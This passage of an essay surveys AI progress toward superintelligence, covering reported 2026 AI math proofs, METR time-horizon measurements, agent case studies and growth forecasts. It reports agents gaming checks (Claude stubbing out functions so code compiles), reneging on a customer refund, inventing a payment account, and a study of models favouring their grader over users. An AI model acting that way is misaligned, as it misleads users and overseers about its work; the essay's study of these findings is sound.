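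On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. A zero with real part β makes the count swing around its expected value by roughly x^β. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every relevant zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which keeps the swings about as small as they can be. Near x = 10^12, the swings would then be on the order of a million. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would make them about 16 times as large, apart from constant factors.

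*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The hardest shows that, throughout arbitrarily late ranges of x, certain weighted sums over the primes never exceed their expected values by much more than √x. The next shows that a nontrivial zero of the zeta function to the right of the line at real part 1/2 would eventually make the sums exceed that limit. The last uses the symmetry of these zeros about the line to conclude that if none lie to its right, none lie to its left.

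Alpöge made an important contribution to the proof. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler kind of number system, and Alpöge wanted to adapt Sergei Stepanov's argument for that version. The argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one family of highly symmetrical functions into another. For a sum over numbers up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand links. Claude also did much of the technical work in areas where Alpöge is not an expert.

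Mathematicians had reason to be careful, because claimed proofs appear every year and are almost always wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, which is probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks.

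In December, Anthropic gave a counterexample for the invariant subspace problem in a five-page paper signed by Claude. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. In ordinary space, for example, rotating a globe maps its axis to itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

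Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers. According to GeekRadar (December 2026), the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which are topologically equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it.

### Combining ideas and creating new ones

These results refute the claim that models can only restate what people already know. They are consistent with the weaker claim that models interpolate in the conceptual sense, by recombining existing ideas. That is a fair description of the unit distance proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the proof, read part of the model's reasoning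 and credited it with original and ingenious ideas. Bubeck and Shankar probably disagree less about the proof than about whether an unexpected use of a known tool is a new idea.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the distinction between combining ideas and creating them "very thin", and questions whether people are good at creating new ones. Mullainathan thinks the unit distance proof is real conceptual progress. If so, the best candidate for its new concept is the decision to hold the range of points fixed while the number system grows. Others can try this small, general idea on other problems, but it may not work on many of them. Sawin considered two closely related problems and found serious obstacles to using the idea in either.

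The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell considers it creative to join two unexpected things and make them work. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she compares the unit distance result with EURISKO, an early program that combined mathematical ideas mechanically. EURISKO produced hundreds of combinations, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Mitchell doesn't know how many wrong paths the OpenAI model explored or how it identified the right one. Unlike EURISKO, the model made the selection itself, generating a complete proof in one go. People worked with it afterwards only to improve the writing.

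The Riemann proof is a harder case. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, and compares the approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. Zador is not a mathematician, and the comparison is doubtful because Deep Blue chose from a short list of legal moves, while nobody gave Claude a list that included a chain of a thousand theta lifts. The chain uses existing tools, but it supplies a substitute for multiplicity that number theorists had lacked. If others find this substitute useful, they may regard it as a new concept.

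Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. The proof may make such a connection. According to Zador, Tao thought as recently as October that the problem was beyond current AI and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's "Move 37", a move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake.

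Mathematicians will need longer to reach a firm judgment of the proof's concepts. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), written on the day of the announcements, ranked the results by how well people had understood them and placed the Riemann proof last. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

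Any list of successes also leaves out the failures. Wood warns that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, notes that the best autonomous results up to May came from working through whole lists of problems. If a model attempts 1,000 problems and solves 20, those 20 may have been unusually easy for AI, even if people had failed to solve them. This objection is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035.

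Many mathematicians think the goal of mathematics is understanding, which a count of solved problems doesn't measure. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for that goal. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit not only for new proofs but also for a "motivated explanation", one that makes a result feel natural. Tao's account of the Jacobian map is an example of such an explanation.

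The medallists are mainly concerned with what mathematics is for, and a system could reason toward any goal without teaching people anything. But their argument also affects how much we can learn about AI from the proofs. When a person proved a major theorem, colleagues could usually assume that the person had ideas that would work on other problems. With a 17-million-line proof, they have to check by trying its methods on other problems. There is some early evidence that the methods will work, since the same method proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a large family of related functions, and Alpöge expects it to go further.

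### Fields where checking is slow

A proof checker can reject bad guesses quickly, but experiments take longer and can give wrong results. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 explanations for a disease, of which 10 are right. An experiment that detects 80 percent of true explanations but wrongly confirms 5 percent of false ones would pass about 8 true explanations and 50 false ones. Repeating the experiment on those 58 would leave about 6 of the 10 true explanations and 2 or 3 false ones. Each round could take months in a laboratory or years in patients.

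In medicine, AI has produced results that experiments support. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein, TNIK, as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design a drug that blocks the protein. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug, rentosertib, or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results suggest that both the target and the drug are worth pursuing, but the trial mainly tested safety and each group had fewer than 20 patients, so only a larger and longer trial can establish how well the drug works.

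In early 2025, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini model, how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis was that these pieces attach to the tails of many different viruses. The team had reached the same conclusion after years of experiments but had not yet published it. However, the system had access to an earlier paper in which the team reported that such DNA takes tails from viruses. The remaining step was valuable but fairly short, and the paper would count as a large hint on Gowers's measure.

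As in the unit distance proof, AI in both cases found a promising combination of existing knowledge in a field with too many possibilities for people to explore. But more work remained afterwards in biology and medicine, because people still had to run the experiments, and a wrong hypothesis could have wasted years of their work.

Confirmation can take even longer in fundamental physics. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and detectors first picked them up in 2015. Sanderson also discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast how confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. A model that proposed an equally deep theory today might therefore get no clear reward for it in the near term. The historical models in the Einstein test avoid the wait, but they are still too weak to settle the question. The results on fluids do not settle it either, because they are theorems about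 equations. Real water consists of molecules, so a blow-up marks a point where the equations stop describing it.

Slow checking affects some scientific goals more than others. As Computational Complexity points out, people would welcome a cheaper and better cancer treatment from AI without caring who or what found it. A company could test a few candidate treatments at once and would need only one to work. A new theory of physics is harder to judge this way, because decades may pass before it makes a testable prediction that differs from the old theory's.

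### Choosing questions and building theories

People posed all six problems in the table, in most cases decades before AI solved them, and had already recognized that the questions were precise, important and perhaps answerable. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a September interview with Lisha Li of the investment firm a16z, Litt said that models could combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but still struggled to build theories and identify the right questions. The Riemann proof came less than three months later, but it does not contradict him because it answered an old question.

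Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. His prediction about harder problems has held up well so far. But mathematicians have no equivalent of a proof checker for theory building, and they may need years to learn whether a new definition is useful.

This gap is less damaging to the claim about superintelligence than it may seem, because the system in the claim only has to reason toward goals that people give it. It does not have to decide for itself which subjects, such as the primes, are interesting. But large goals contain smaller questions that nobody has asked. A system told to explain dark matter would have to decide which measurements to take and perhaps invent the quantities to measure. Similarly, in AI research, a better learning method may depend on an idea that no one has yet stated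 as a problem.

Proof checkers could help test part of this ability. Researchers could ask a model to write new definitions and general theorems for a field, then measure how much these additions shorten the proofs of results the model had not yet seen. A good theory should shorten many proofs at once. The measure would miss theories whose main value is to suggest new questions, but it is quick to calculate, and developers could use it as a reward.

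## How well AI agents pursue goals in the world

Proving a mathematical conjecture is an unusually convenient goal, because it can be stated exactly in one sentence and a proof checker can check whether a proof is correct. Most goals people might give an AI system are vaguer, and many depend on customers, suppliers or physical objects that the system cannot fully control.

### How an agent works

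Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find and fix the fault that stops customers from paying on the shop's website. Ordinary software called a scaffold puts the request into the model's context, along with a list of tools for opening files, running programs and searching the web. The model writes a short plan and a command, perhaps to attempt a test payment. When the result comes back, such as an error message from the bank, the model revises the plan. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

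An LLM agent's goal is a passage of text in its context, so the owner can give the agent a completely different goal by typing a different sentence. LLM agents therefore already accept almost any goal, but it is still unclear how many of those goals they can reach.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced a metric based on this measure, the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

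METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two people who needed one hour and four hours would give a task length of two hours. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got a passing score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which has this form when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

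p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need, not the time the agent takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The paper also reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth has sped up since the summer of 2025, when METR's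 *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019.

The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if METR hired unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people failed.

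Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth more impressive, because all of it took place where difficulty rises more steeply.

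### What half the time means for long work

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half their assignments. The curve gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be dependable. If k is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, 90 percent on tasks of 3 hours, and 99 percent on tasks of 16 minutes. These figures are only illustrative because k varies between models. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, which would take many very short tasks to measure and could be distorted by a few broken ones.

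Long projects make the problem worse when each stage depends on the one before. A project with ten 27-hour stages would take about seven weeks of full-time work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each stage would finish all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

Checking for failures and retrying can make such a project more likely to succeed. If a test reveals each failure and the agent gets five independent attempts at every stage, its chance of passing a stage rises to 97 percent and of finishing the project to 73 percent. Real attempts are not independent, however. METR reports that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each stage had a one-in-three chance of being impossible for an agent, the agent would complete a ten-stage project less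 than 2 percent of the time, however often it retried.

A person can help by replacing a stage the agent cannot do with one it can, or by dividing the work into pieces far shorter than the agent's horizon. METR does not count work that divides easily as a long task, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour problems. Debugging a complex system is a long task when each repair reveals a fault that makes sense only in light of the previous ones.

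### Work that is hard to score

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project might finish it much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

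The November update added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

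Models are improving at this work too. METR's researchers rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design could apparently meet that bar without being one METR would use. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This limits what the 27-hour figure can show, since it covers the kind of work that reinforcement learning can most easily improve. Nobody has a comparable figure for choosing a research direction or managing a team.

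Horizons also differ between kinds of checkable work. In its 2025 comparison, METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but were growing at a similar rate. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

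An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't apply one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. They define a model's goal-directedness as how fully it uses its capabilities toward its given goal, and measure it on tasks that combine several skills. They test each skill separately, calculate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compare that with how well it actually does.

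In some of the tasks, the model can measure the heights of blocks only with random error. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error in proportion to the square root of their number, so the average of 16 measurements is four times as accurate as a single one. If a model takes and averages measurements correctly when asked to, but measures each block only once when its goal is to build a tower, it has the skill but has failed to use it.

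Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025, before most of the growth in time horizons, so the result is weak evidence of how goal-directed current models are. A similar shortcoming was still visible in spring 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 worked out what the keys did in one ARC-AGI-3 game but never combined them into a plan.

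A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also examines what happens inside the model. Its agent moves through a grid toward a target, and probes of the model's activations recover a rough map of where the agent and target are. The agent's moves are broadly consistent with that map. The study warns that success becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as the system becomes more capable, because the system might do what people ask as a way to pursue different goals.

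### Software

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that translating Bun's 535,496 lines would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. The agents took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computation at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied the model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

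Sumner first spent about three hours working out rules with Claude for turning Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, which made them less likely to accept the writer's assumptions.

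Sumner still had to intervene. Early on, the copies interfered with one another's work by running commands that temporarily hid or discarded unsaved changes in shared files. Later, Claude took the goal of getting every part of the program to compile as permission to replace faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner monitored the output for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when he found such problems.

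The project was also unusually easy to check. The old program showed what the new one should do, and Bun's existing tests, which made over a million checks, worked for both versions. The Rust version passed all of them on every supported platform before Sumner adopted it. Users and developers later found 19 new bugs, all since fixed. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

By METR's standard, much of this work was a large collection of short tasks, so it doesn't contradict a horizon of 27 hours. It is still strong evidence about what agents can achieve, because a lot of valuable work can be divided the same way once someone finds a good way to divide it. Here a person did much of the dividing and also decided that the translation was worth doing.

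### Persuasion

People cannot check persuasion as precisely as software, but they can measure it quickly by asking people's opinions or counting donations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that, in a single conversation on a set topic, AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

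Influencing people over months may be much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

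The comparison shows that skill at persuasion in one conversation does not automatically add up over many, but it doesn't establish why. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise and could not make its case directly, so it may have had far less opportunity to persuade. An agent trying to change a country's policy could argue openly instead, but it would have to reach voters who had not agreed to talk to it, compete with opponents who might also have AI, and sustain its effect until an election.

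### Running a business

Running a business combines many short tasks that agents do well, such as writing to suppliers, with a goal that takes months to reach. For about a month in March and April 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and told some customers to pay into an account it had made up.

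Newer models with better tools did better. When Anthropic reported on the second phase in December 2025, the shop had expanded to other cities and mostly stopped losing money. One improvement was a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But the agent was still too quick to go along with requests. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that American law bans such contracts.

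Andon Labs also has a test, Vending-Bench 2, in which AI agents run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

Several generations of models have appeared since these trials, so current agents would probably do better. The mistakes are still informative because most of them involved other people, who can learn an agent's weaknesses and exploit them. For example, a customer who discovers that the agent gives discounts to anyone who asks will tell others. An agent that runs a company has to cope with this, and tasks with fixed tests, such as writing code that compiles, don't measure whether it can.

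### Physical work

George Hotz, whose company comma sells a driving-assistance device about as complex as a mobile phone, doubts that intelligence is what limits most physical projects. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he describes suppliers sending the wrong part, a component failing after 20 minutes, and a chip warping in the oven that solders it to the board. Shipping by boat from China takes three weeks. A factory needs three months to make a chip, and the process involves hardly any human work that a better thinker could speed up.

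Hotz accepts that people can manage all these problems, so his objection is mostly about speed. If an agent needed twelve rounds of chip design, each based on measurements of the last chip, it would spend three years waiting for the factory. An agent that reasoned better might need fewer rounds, because it could catch more faults in simulation or put several designs in one batch. But some faults appear only in the finished object, so some projects would still take more than one attempt. The objection is therefore strong against forecasts that AI will transform manufacturing within weeks, but weak against the claim that an AI system could eventually run a factory.

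Robots face a more basic difficulty because the objects they handle differ from one attempt to the next. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that one robot running its latest model had made espresso for 13 hours and another had folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. The developers combined human demonstrations, corrections and reinforcement learning on the robots' own attempts, and more than doubled the robots' hourly output on some of the hardest tasks.

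These are long runs of short tasks, and the developers trained the model for each of them. They show that robots can become reliable at chosen jobs, which may be enough for many factories. A system that reasons toward any goal would also have to repair an unfamiliar boiler or set up a laboratory it had never seen. Another reason to expect slower progress in robotics is METR's 2025 estimate that Tesla's self-driving software was improving at about one doubling every 20 months, far more slowly than the agents METR tested on software.

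An agent without a robot can still act physically by hiring people. It could design an experiment, order the materials and send instructions to a technician. Hiring people lets the agent attempt many more goals, but it also exposes the agent to the kind of manipulation and misunderstanding that cost Claude's shop money.

### Whose goal the agent pursues

The definition of superintelligence assumes that the system pursues the goal people give it. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which may differ slightly from that goal. An agent that learns to write correct reports and one that learns to write reports that look correct to the grader can behave identically throughout training.

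*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its users or developers. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. For example, if a model learns that its users want short answers but its grader prefers long ones, and it starts to write longer answers, it is following the grader. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often.

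The experiment used a single run of a 2025 model and left out the safety training that companies normally add before release. It shows that reinforcement learning can push a model toward pleasing its grader, but not how strongly released models do so. The tendency does little harm where a grader measures exactly what the user wants, as a proof checker does. It matters more for research advice or company strategy, where the easiest way to a high score may be to convince the grader, and where people would find the tendency hardest to notice.

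An agent can also follow its instructions too literally. The prompt in Vending-Bench 2 told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The agent promised a customer a refund, then decided to keep the money, which served the stated goal but is not what most shop owners would want. Claude's empty functions in the Bun project were similar, since they would have let the code compile. Sumner could correct this with one new rule because he was reading the output and knew what a good result looked like. On a task too long or difficult for anyone to follow, the user might find out about such a problem only when the result failed.

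### Where the range of achievable goals ends

Agents supervised by a person can now pursue almost any goal that people normally reach through a computer, and they do best when the work divides into parts that software can test. Records of ordinary work inside AI companies show that unsupervised agents can pursue a much narrower range of goals.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google about the tasks their employees give to agents. At 80 percent success, he estimates that the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. For the best models available in September, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

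Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than taking them directly from METR's tests. The results are probably too high, because METR's figure of up to 27 hours is for 50 percent success, and a model's 80 percent horizon has to be shorter than that. Employees may also give agents tasks that no one could complete from the instructions alone, which would make the real horizons look too short.

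The gap is much smaller at 50 percent success. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The real horizon is therefore probably a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Combined with Naam's estimate, this means making a task about 15 times longer lowers the success rate only from 80 to 46 percent, so length seems to explain only part of the failures. Agents sometimes complete work that would take a person half a day, yet fail at one in five tasks that would take a few minutes, perhaps because the tasks they fail depend on something they don't know or can't check.

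A 46 percent success rate on half a day's work is already very useful to someone who can inspect the result. It is much less useful for a goal such as running a hospital, where many small decisions depend on one another and nobody can undo the worst mistakes.

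## How soon it could happen

Projections of when superintelligence might arrive extend measured trends, so anyone can check the arithmetic and change the assumptions. Expert forecasts can take account of things that no trend records, such as unpublished results, but experts usually cannot show how they derived a date from them. If current trends continue, superintelligence could arrive within five years, but only if the abilities that researchers cannot yet measure well improve about as fast as those they can.

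### Growth in computing power

Genewein and colleagues start with the inputs to AI, which are easier to forecast than its abilities. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Algorithms have also improved, so that each year developers need only about a third as much computation to reach a given level of performance. Multiplying the three rates gives

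1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. This is their estimate of the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that combines more hardware with better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth between two models as how much more computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms. For example, twice the computing power and algorithms that need half as much of it make a fourfold increase.

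Suppose developers build an AGI that is so expensive they can run only 1,000 copies, and individual models then stop improving. With tenfold growth a year, developers could run 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five, or a million copies at 100 times the speed. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Copies after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Genewein and colleagues | 10-fold | 100 million |
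| Algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold | 22.5-fold | 5.8 billion |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5-fold | 1.8 million |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5-fold | 7,600 |

The sixfold rate comes from a newer estimate for modern models, which Genewein and colleagues also cite. Investment is probably the least secure of the three factors. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, a budget of $100 billion would become almost $10 trillion in five years. Investors would provide that much only if AI earned enormous revenues.

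The calculation also treats efficiency in training a model and efficiency in running it as the same. The threefold figure describes the cost of training a model to a given standard, but the number of copies depends on the cost of running it, which may fall at a different rate. More importantly, the calculation assumes that AGI already exists, so it doesn't estimate when AGI will arrive. It supports the claim that superintelligence could follow AGI within a few years if millions of human-level copies can work together well enough to outperform large groups of experts.

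Nobody knows how much each increase in effective compute will improve AI's abilities before AGI. Genewein and colleagues think abilities could grow in proportion to effective compute, or each further step could require several times as much as the last. In the second case, abilities would improve only steadily even if effective compute grew tenfold each year.

### Extending METR's trend to a year of work

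METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measures ability more directly. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, so a one-year horizon is 74 times as long:

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings

6.2 × 3.6 ≈ 22 months

On this trend, models would reach a one-year horizon in autumn 2028. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones affect that date most. The figures for higher success rates use the earlier illustrative curve, with k set to 1.

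| Assumption | Months to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 |
| The true horizon is now 62 hours | 18 |
| The true horizon is now 12 hours | 27 |
| 80 percent success instead of 50 | 30 |
| Doubling every seven months, the earlier rate | 43 |
| 99 percent success instead of 50 | 46 |

An error in the estimate of today's horizon changes the date by only a few months, while slower growth and a stricter reliability requirement can each add about two years. The faster growth rate is recent. Part of the acceleration may have come from developers giving reinforcement learning a larger share of their computing power, and that share cannot keep rising for long.

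Measurement will get harder as horizons lengthen. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites a 12-hour estimate with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. To measure a one-year horizon the same way, METR would have to pay people to spend a year on each task, and by the time they finished, the models would be out of date.

The extension also assumes that progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks without such checks.

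AI agents' time horizons may also be shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In a September 2026 comparison of the two, Naam estimated that the tasks OpenAI's agents completed 80 percent of the time were only about 12 minutes long. Going from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings, or four years at METR's rate, compared with the 30 months in the table. If the horizon for real work grows as fast as the one for benchmarks, this gap would delay the result by about a year and a half but not prevent it.

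Some evidence suggests that progress on real research tasks is not much slower than progress on benchmarks. OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, or 2.85-fold, in seven months. With k again set to 1, the horizon grew by the same factor, doubling about every 4.6 months. This is a rough estimate from two points, and researchers may have learned over those months which tasks to give to agents.

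A model with a one-year horizon would be far from superintelligence. It would complete half of all one-year software projects, matching a skilled person's work on those projects. Genewein and colleagues require a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If that counts as a ten-year task, the same trend reaches it in 34 months, in autumn 2029. If it counts as a single task of 100,000 person-years, the trend takes 82 months, until autumn 2033. The true equivalent could be anywhere between ten and 100,000 years, or outside that range, because METR's measure does not cover work that a large group can divide up.

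### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could progress from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up models, data and computing power, or discover substantially different methods. Superintelligence could also come from large groups of AGI agents, or from AI that improves AI. Progress on one route would help the others, so the gains could multiply.

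Scaling is the only route with enough history to base a forecast on. It has limits, because a larger search doesn't help if there are too many possibilities. The best chess programs, for example, examine a tiny fraction of possible continuations, and their strength depends on choosing which ones. Current models also gain less and less from longer reasoning. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that, in practice, more capable individual models will need better ideas as well as more computing power.

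A new method could remove such limits at any time, but nobody can forecast when. Even after someone invents it, other researchers may not recognise its value until they test it at large scale. Those tests would be expensive, and the method might need different chips and software from those that companies have already bought.

Groups of agents could make up for a lack of progress in individual models. Like human organisations, they would gain partly from working in parallel and partly from combining different skills, but today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel. AI groups would also have other advantages. For example, an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, so a company might need far fewer layers of management.

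Recursive self-improvement could be the fastest route, and it is also the hardest to predict. Suppose AI's ability doubles in the first 12 months, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time because better AI speeds up the research. The total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

so ability would grow without limit within five years. This is called hyperbolic growth. If each doubling instead took 20 percent more time because the remaining problems were harder, five doublings would take more than seven years. In reality, shortages of energy, chips or time for experiments would slow hyperbolic growth long before it became infinite. Genewein and colleagues do not know how soon that would happen, and a small difference in how quickly research gets harder can decide which of the two cases applies.

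### What could slow progress

Apart from the abstraction barrier, Genewein and colleagues list six potential bottlenecks, each with a way in which developers might overcome it.

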